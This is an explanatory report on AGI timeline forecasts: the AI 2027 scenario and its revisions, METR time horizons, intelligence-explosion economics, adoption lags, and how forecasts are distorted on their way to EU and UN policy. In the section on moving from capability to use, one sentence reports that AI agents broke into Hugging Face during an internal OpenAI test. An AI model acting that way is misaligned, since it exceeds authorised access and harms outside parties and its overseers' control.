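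An invented example shows why this feedback matters. Suppose four steps remain before a milestone, and each would take researchers 12 months without AI. AI now doubles their pace. If the pace stays there, they finish in 24 months. If each completed step improves AI enough to raise the pace by half, the steps take 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, or about 14 months in all. But if each step also needs twice as much work as the one before, they take 6, 8, 10.7 and 14.2 months, or about 39 months in all. Each step then takes longer than the last, even though AI makes the researchers nearly seven times as fast by the end.

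An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. It can happen only if the gains from better AI outpace the growing difficulty of the research. Forecasters disagree about whether this will happen, and a model contains an assumption about it even if its author never states one.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project

The best-known forecast that relies on feedback is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the scenario, summarises it. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually during 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent by early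 2028, while the United States and China race each other.

A scenario follows one path in detail, so its dates are not median forecasts. When AI 2027 came out, some of its contributors already had medians later than 2027, but many readers took the title as a prediction for that year.

In December 2025 the project released a new model. It has a stage in which AI automates coding and another in which AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. After that, the question is whether AI-run research can keep accelerating. The inputs include computing power, the labour of human researchers and METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. Besides the Automated Coder, its milestones include:

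- the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research as a whole
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work
- superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario) | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
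| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article in the Japanese technology press, the December 2025 model gave later dates partly because it took more account of physical limits such as power shortages, slow data-centre construction and chip supply. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that, two months later, the team judged that AI had progressed at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace and expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

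By November 2026 the team's forecasts had become much earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes team member Eli Lifland, who had recently expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in about 2030 and now gave a median of 2027. All the team's forecasters thought that it would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI development by much. The team now expected it about four years before the December model's date for an Automated Coder, which is an easier milestone. The November forecasts also drew on the forecasters' own judgement, so a change in the model does not explain the whole shift.

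Lifland said that the biggest single influence was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured abilities, and that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

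Different values in that range change the forecast considerably. If a milestone were 36 months away at the old pace, it would be 28 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 18 at double and 12 at triple, even without further feedback. Outsiders have limited means of checking the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the feedback is weaker than in the November forecasts.

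Still, the forecasters had reason to change their minds, because Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to progress accelerating the way it did, according to thezvi. But one company's redacted data can move a forecast by three years, so a forum that plans around the latest median may have to change its plans every few months.

### Messy work

Unlike many important jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and usually have answers that a program can check. Witkin points to METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. In real work, people often have to cooperate or compete with others, use limited resources carefully and avoid mistakes that they cannot undo, but few or none of the tasks in METR's original study tested these things.

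The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would take longer than someone who knows the project well. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas beyond software, such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends in these areas but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

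The November 2026 measurements included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Companies train AI to program partly by rewarding it for correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. Choosing a new research direction presents the same difficulty, so the results matter for forecasting models that depend on AI improving its own research taste.

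OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, reports how often AI agents succeeded at real tasks from OpenAI researchers' work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

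These figures show fast progress from a much lower level than METR's. In October, agents still failed half of OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, months after METR had estimated Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The gap is larger at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that agents reach this rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the general capability index would predict a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, which can be up to ten times as long as an expert in the field would take. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a threefold gap.

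With a four-month doubling time, AI would take about 37 months to get from 16 minutes to 167 hours, compared with 13.5 months from the benchmark's 50% horizon. It would still reach month-long research tasks before the end of 2029. Naam's longer timelines depend more on his finding that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's trend.

### Reliability

An AI that fails half the time is useful if somebody can easily check its work and try again, but much less useful for running a power grid. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success shows nothing about reliable performance, and he regards unreliability as the main problem with current AI.

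METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result, but a rough estimate is possible. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the idea that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. If so, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR's curve, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, would give about 4 minutes.

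Time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels. If METR is right and horizons double every four months, requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% on tasks of a given length would delay the forecast by about 24 to 31 months.

### From capability to use

Even a correct date for a capability does not show when people will use it. After Mythos Preview's record result, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that the record alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control. Customers may not want a new product either. Observer reports that OpenAI had disappointing results when it tested a feature that let people buy from Walmart inside ChatGPT. Observer also suggests that the AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets,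 even if all progress stopped now. That is a guess, but a lag that long would delay the economic effects of a 2027 breakthrough until well into the 2030s.

Some risks would not depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI. A company can use a new model for its own research months before selling it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI test. A slow rollout in hospitals and offices would give governments more time to prepare for job losses, but little extra time to prepare for accidents inside an AI company.

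## Why forecasters disagree, and how past forecasts have fared

Two forecasters can accept the same benchmark results and still predict arrival dates for AGI that are decades apart. They may disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development, how soon new abilities will change the economy, whether today's methods can reach AGI at all, and whether chips, electricity or money will run short before they do.

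### Whether AI research by AI compounds

In a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, all but two said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). They disagree much more about how likely such an explosion is.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent recent case for taking that possibility seriously. Its co-authors include Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that gain from high expectations of AI, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also hopes the industry slows down.

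Chan and colleagues begin by estimating the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one set of tests, AI models generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that AI with expert-level research skills would cost about as much to run as today's models.

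Whether those researchers would keep speeding up progress depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Economists describe this with *r*, roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds enough labour to make the next one arrive sooner, and gradually slows down when *r* is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used historical data from three areas of AI research to estimate *r*, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9.

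Using an average of those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the previous one. At the recent pace, the first would take 4.5 months. The total for nine doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

AI would then be improving more than ten times as fast as it is today. But if *r* were only slightly lower, at about 0.9, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about 54 months. Ho and Whitfill's data allow for this, since their 90% range extends below 1 in two of the three areas. They warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

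The calculation also leaves out the time spent waiting for training runs to finish. From the third doubling onwards, each would take less than three months, and the ninth would take about two weeks, but a large training run can last three months or more. AI could improve that quickly only if most gains came from modifying existing models instead of training new ones. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the length of each cycle of AI self-improvement as crucial, and concludes that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Ord also describes an intermediate possibility, in which growth is faster than exponential but never runs away.

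Chan and colleagues' calculation starts only after AI has taken over all AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop could already sustain itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and find that the loop sustains itself if:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

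They estimate the first term at 1 and the third at 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5. This means each extra point must make research more than about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers said in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points in little more than a year. That is a gain of roughly 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, and it falls short of the required 15%.

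The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which gives a return of 1. But they also list other estimates of algorithmic progress. Putting those into the same formula gives:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
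|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a 9% gain would already be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their productivity. If AI only doubled their productivity, each point added about 4%, which is below every threshold in the table.

Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are approaching it. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much larger and that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He stresses that better data is needed and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

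METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided some better data in November. It estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, based partly on benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

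METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A real doubling of productivity would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had sped them up.

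Even if the pace of progress really doubled, that would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because progress could then stay at the new speed. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each new model must increase the pace again by a large enough amount.

The report still surprised some well-informed people. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower too. In September it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the new findings cross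 the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

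### From capability to economic and political effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would change society quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Progress at one stage does not guarantee equal progress at the next. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and working practices around small motors instead of one central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could matter as much as electricity, but they expect its effects to spread over decades too, especially in areas such as medicine where mistakes can do serious harm.

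Later in 2025 they wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes the opposite outcome. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger form of AGI, and that it would no longer be normal if this happened and people deployed the system within a few years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon such a system will exist and how quickly the world would adopt it.

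Data on adoption mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Negele and colleagues found that early use of AI agents in office work had mixed results, which some companies blamed on their disorganised data.

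Revenue data suggest a faster change. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's has grown even faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks Anthropic's growth may slow now that the company has caught up with OpenAI. Revenue also leaves out some of the value people get from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and the implied benefit was much larger than the companies' revenue.

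Both kinds of data can be right if a few industries buy a lot of AI while most have barely started. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that companies usually adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and that their productivity then rises quickly for a short time. It gives electricity as an example, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Factories reached that point at different times, so each could gain quickly even though the whole economy took decades. AI would transform the economy faster if it became useful enough for many industries at once, a possibility that today's small average effects cannot rule out.

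Political effects may come sooner than economic ones. Chan and colleagues describe how a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. The state would need access to a very capable model but not widespread adoption by hospitals, banks and factories. Governments and voters have also reacted before most firms noticed any effect on productivity. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the Trump administration reconsidered its hands-off approach after seeing what Mythos could do.

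### Whether current methods are enough

Some researchers think faster work on today's methods will not lead to AGI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI's growing contribution to research. For example, AI models could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one test in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic had shown only faster coding under human control. He thinks AGI will need new ideas. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues more specifically that models trained mainly to predict text do not learn enough about how the physical world works, and that AI needs an internal model of the world that it can use to plan.

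The models' uneven abilities partly support this view. Negele and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude could sometimes do hours of a junior programmer's work but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. 80,000 Hours' 2026 review of the evidence, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, discusses newer experiments in which AI manages a real shop and café. It still lists the gap between tidy problems and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

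According to Noahpinion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar to competitive programming and well-defined mathematics. In those fields, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Patel sees AI research as similar because an AI can change a training method and measure whether the next model improves. He estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would do about 50 times as much work each week.

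This argument is stronger for AI research than for everything else AGI would have to do. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in software and mathematics but remain slow in work that is harder to check. In that case, the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone might arrive well before the expert panel's AGI.

AI may also be unable to do some parts of research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes making AI cheaper to run from making it able to do more research tasks. Cheaper AI provides more labour for the tasks AI already does, but it cannot take over tasks AI does badly, such as choosing a promising new direction. An intelligence explosion based mostly on lower running costs could stall when only those tasks remained.

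Marcus may be right that AGI needs new ideas, but researchers could find them next year or in 40 years. Anna, the forecaster from the earlier example, thinks AI lacks one important idea but still gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving within three years. A change in methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three measures, reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast, although a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Some people would call reasoning models a new idea and others a refinement of an old one, so it is hard to say whose prediction these results support.

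### Compute, power and money

Much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power, and companies cannot increase that power at the same rate forever. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Companies can make up the difference for a while by moving chips from experiments to final training runs. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute on final runs. If its share of the world's chips stayed the same and its training runs grew 4.5 times a year, final runs would use all of its research compute by about 2031. The shift would start to slow progress before then, because researchers need experiments to find better algorithms.

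Analysts also began to expect slower progress because some recent gains came from a one-time advantage. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement from reasoning models came from giving them more time to think. Companies could increase that time quickly at first, but further increases require many more chips.

Money could run short too. AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money instead of revenue, so they depend on investors continuing to expect large profits. If AI raises productivity too slowly, the economy may not grow enough to pay for ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also point to local resistance, which has stopped $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years.

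People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that better software would let companies achieve more with the chips they have. That answer holds only if researchers can keep testing their ideas with small experiments. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but methods that work on small models do not always work on large ones. METR reported seeing no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis behind this finding.

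If forecasters expect progress to slow around 2030, a small disagreement about the years before the slowdown can put their median forecasts far apart. Suppose two forecasters both expect progress to slow sharply in 2031. One gives AGI a 52% chance of arriving before then, so her median is just before the slowdown. The other gives it a 40% chance, followed by a 1.5% chance in each later year if it hasn't yet arrived, so his median is about 2043. Their estimates for the years before 2031 differ by only 12 percentage points, but their medians are at least twelve years apart.

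### The record so far

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project graded its measurable predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive in about mid-2029 instead of early 2028. According to a summary by the technology company Apolo, AI did worse than expected on an important coding benchmark and sped up research less than expected, while OpenAI's revenue met the forecast of about $18 billion.

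The AI Futures Project has both raised and lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. A lower estimate largely explains why its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. METR's report on Anthropic then moved the forecasts earlier again. Zvi thinks Anthropic's doubled pace is several months ahead of the original scenario. He is comparing research speed in late 2026, while the 65% grade covers several measures in 2025, so both assessments can be correct.

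According to Longterm Wiki, some newspapers made the change in the project's forecasts look larger than it was by comparing the most likely years from old forecasts with the medians from new ones. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten explained that Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion was 2027, but his median was already 2028. Forecasts with a long tail of late dates usually have a median later than the most likely year, so this comparison can show a delay even when the forecast has not changed.

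Experts have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. AI models did so in July 2025. The institute's panel made a similar mistake about time horizons in spring 2026.

Sceptics have also missed some of this progress. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some commentators declared that AI had stalled, but Negele and colleagues note that the model's scores on several widely used benchmarks were in line with earlier trends.

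People who lead or helped create the industry have more often expected too much, especially when they predicted effects on work. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Even at Anthropic, which he runs, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, fourteen months later. He was right that the share would rise very quickly but wrong about the date. In April 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. By both dates, there was still no AI that most researchers accept as better than people at everything.

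Hinton made a famous mistake of this kind in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for decisions. In June 2026, he said that AI might match Albert Einstein within 20 years but perhaps not in the next few, as Fortune (2026) reports. This is consistent with his later warning about the next 18 months if he thinks such an early date is possible but unlikely.

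Clark's prediction will be easier to judge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he gave a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. But the evidence will probably be inside an AI company, and one outcome cannot show whether 60% was the right number. That would take many such predictions, with about 60% of them coming true.

These examples suggest that benchmark scores will rise somewhat faster than experts forecast, and that effects on jobs will arrive somewhat later than executives forecast. But the examples are not a fair sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed or succeeded and forget most of the cautious ones. The AI Futures Project also graded its own work.

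The record is much weaker evidence about AGI, because people who were right about benchmarks in 2025 could still be wrong about the last steps to AGI. If Marcus is right, AI could pass almost every existing test and still lack something essential. If Chan and colleagues are right, progress could suddenly become much faster than any past trend. Neither possibility would have affected 2025 test scores much.

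Each year that passes without AGI provides only a little evidence about which forecasts are right. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible at first, and one gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, while the other gives 3%. A year without AGI has a 70% chance of happening if the first is right and a 97% chance if the second is right, so after one such year the second is only about 1.4 times as likely to be right as the first. It would take about seven such years for the second to be ten times as likely.

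## How a forecast reaches a policy forum, and what is lost on the way

Heads of government seldom read surveys of AI researchers or run forecasting models. They hear a forecast from an adviser, a company executive, a famous scientist or an official report, and anyone who passes it on has reason to shorten it. Hinton's warning about the next 18 months, for example, began as an estimate by Christiano but reached newspaper readers with the word "might" and no probability.

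Outsiders can rarely trace a figure back through all these steps. They can for one sentence about AI in a speech on the EU budget, because a campaigner got the European Commission to disclose its sources for that sentence.

### A sentence in a budget speech

At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted the EU's next seven-year budget to be more flexible. She complained that the EU had committed 90% of the current budget from the start (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). AI was her first example of how quickly such a plan can go out of date. During the negotiations for the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

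She did not explain who "we" were, what she meant by human reasoning or how likely it was. She then said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which is hard to square with giving a date only a year away.

The origin of the 2050 figure is also unclear. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model had a median of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI, and respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by about 2061. AI could "approach human reasoning" long before it reached either milestone. If the Commission had forecasts like these in mind, part of the 24-year shift came from replacing a hard milestone with an easier one.

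### What the Commission disclosed

Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. He gives his account in EUobserver's *Von der Leyen caught in AI hype trap*. The Commission answered after more than four months, and only after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, intervened.

The Commission attributed the claim to a review of scientific literature, according to El Periódico's *Científicos de todo el mundo acusan a Von der Leyen de exagerar* (2025). But Shrishak found that the Commission had referred him to essays and books by the technology executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. El Periódico adds that some links in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT, so an official may have used the chatbot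 to look for evidence.

The executives' public statements had been more tentative than the speech. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Huang said in March 2024 that within five years AI might pass any test people take. If the Commission relied on statements like these, its "next year" was the earliest date that one of the three executives considered possible, and the speech left out his caveat.

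### The letter and the reply

On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, as MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories, according to Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. The extract in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) shows that they objected mainly to her sources. They considered the executives' statements marketing, unsupported by empirical evidence or "formal proof". They also wanted the Commission to check companies' claims properly and seek impartial scientific advice.

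A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, von der Leyen had meant that progress was faster than older forecasts suggested and that planners should prepare for different scenarios. A commenter on the post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, on the forecasting-minded forum LessWrong, had read the speech in much the same way.

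This reading fits von der Leyen's argument about the budget but not her words, because "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction. The spokesperson replaced it with a weaker claim that was much easier to support. The date in AI Impacts' survey for machines that outperform people at every task, for instance, had moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.

Others strengthened the original claim as they repeated it. Von der Leyen had said that AI would "approach" human reasoning. In MLex's summary, AI "would reach" it. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described her remark as about AI that surpasses people. Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, dated the speech to November, six months too late. Combs was reporting criticism of the remark and Walsh agreed with that criticism,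 so enthusiasm for AI does not explain these changes.

The correction also came late. The letter came nearly six months after the speech, so the public argument about a forecast for 2026 began only seven weeks before that year started.

### How the claim and the letter have aged

By November 2026, AI had approached human reasoning on exam-style problems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best models correctly answer about 95% of questions on a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

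Outside such tests, von der Leyen's claim looks weaker. The panel still lists reliability, factual accuracy and long projects among AI's limitations, and in October OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If "human reasoning" means doing nearly all non-physical work better than strong professionals, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected it in 2050, the same year von der Leyen had presented as out of date.

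The word "approach" also makes her prediction almost impossible to disprove, because AI that keeps improving is always approaching human ability in some sense. If she had defined the word in May 2025, her critics and supporters could have checked the result by the same standard.

The letter was right about the sources but overstated the scientific case. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories maintained that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. No technology forecast comes with a formal proof, including a forecast of little change, but some data did exist by then. METR had published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, and in July AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. These results were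 evidence that human-level AI might come sooner than people had thought, though they did not show that it was a year away.

Von der Leyen didn't need a date at all. A flexible budget makes sense if the future is uncertain, and she could have used a survey to show how uncertain it was. The next EU budget runs from 2028 to 2034. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the chance of machines outperforming people at every task reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points rises by two percentage points a year, which gives:

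10% + 7 × 2% = 24% by 2034

When asked about "every occupation", the same researchers did not reach a 10% chance until 2037. An official could have written that AI researchers put the chance of machines overtaking people at work before the budget ended at between under 10% and about 24%, depending on the question. That would still have been a good reason to keep some money uncommitted, and much harder to attack.

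### How scientific panels describe the future

The signatories wanted von der Leyen to use impartial scientific advice. The UN set up its scientific panel to give governments such advice. The panel's 40 members cite published research and serve in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres presented their preliminary report on 1 July 2026 with the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The Geneva dialogue on AI governance opened five days later, which left delegations little time to read beyond the summary.

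In Section 3.1 of the report, which covers AI's trajectory, the panel gives figures for the recent past. Epoch AI's index of AI capability has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before. METR's time horizon has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before.

For the future, the panel gives stages instead:

- In the short term, it expects larger models and early agents that handle real-world tasks.
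- In the medium term, it expects progress towards AI that understands cause and effect, along with networks of agents and closer links between AI and robotics.
- In the long term, it expects agents that improve themselves and an "exponential acceleration of the technology".

None of these stages has a year or a probability, so a delegate could not tell whether "long-term" meant 2029 or 2060. Bengio probably has a view on the timing, since he co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues on a possible intelligence explosion. But the panel describes the report as a broad consensus, and its 40 members, from the United States, China, Russia and dozens of other countries, can probably agree more easily on stages without dates.

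The executive summary comes closer to a forecast. The panel writes that if the length of software tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four to seven months, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. This keeps the condition but gives no date. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a 40-hour working week in five to nine months, and tasks that take a working month in about 13 to 24. The panel could therefore have replaced "soon" with a range from August 2026 to March 2028.

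The panel also leaves out the success rate. Its caption describes METR's measure as the difficulty of tasks that an agent "can complete", based on how long they would take a human expert. METR usually reports the horizon at a 50% success rate, and Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% was about a fifth as long. A delegate who saw only the caption might assume that AI could reliably do tasks that it failed about half the time.

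The panel treats economic forecasts differently. Section 3.3 gives a range, from estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It then cites a survey with a median forecast of 1.2% a year for American productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI progresses rapidly, which gives the reader a date, a condition and a source.

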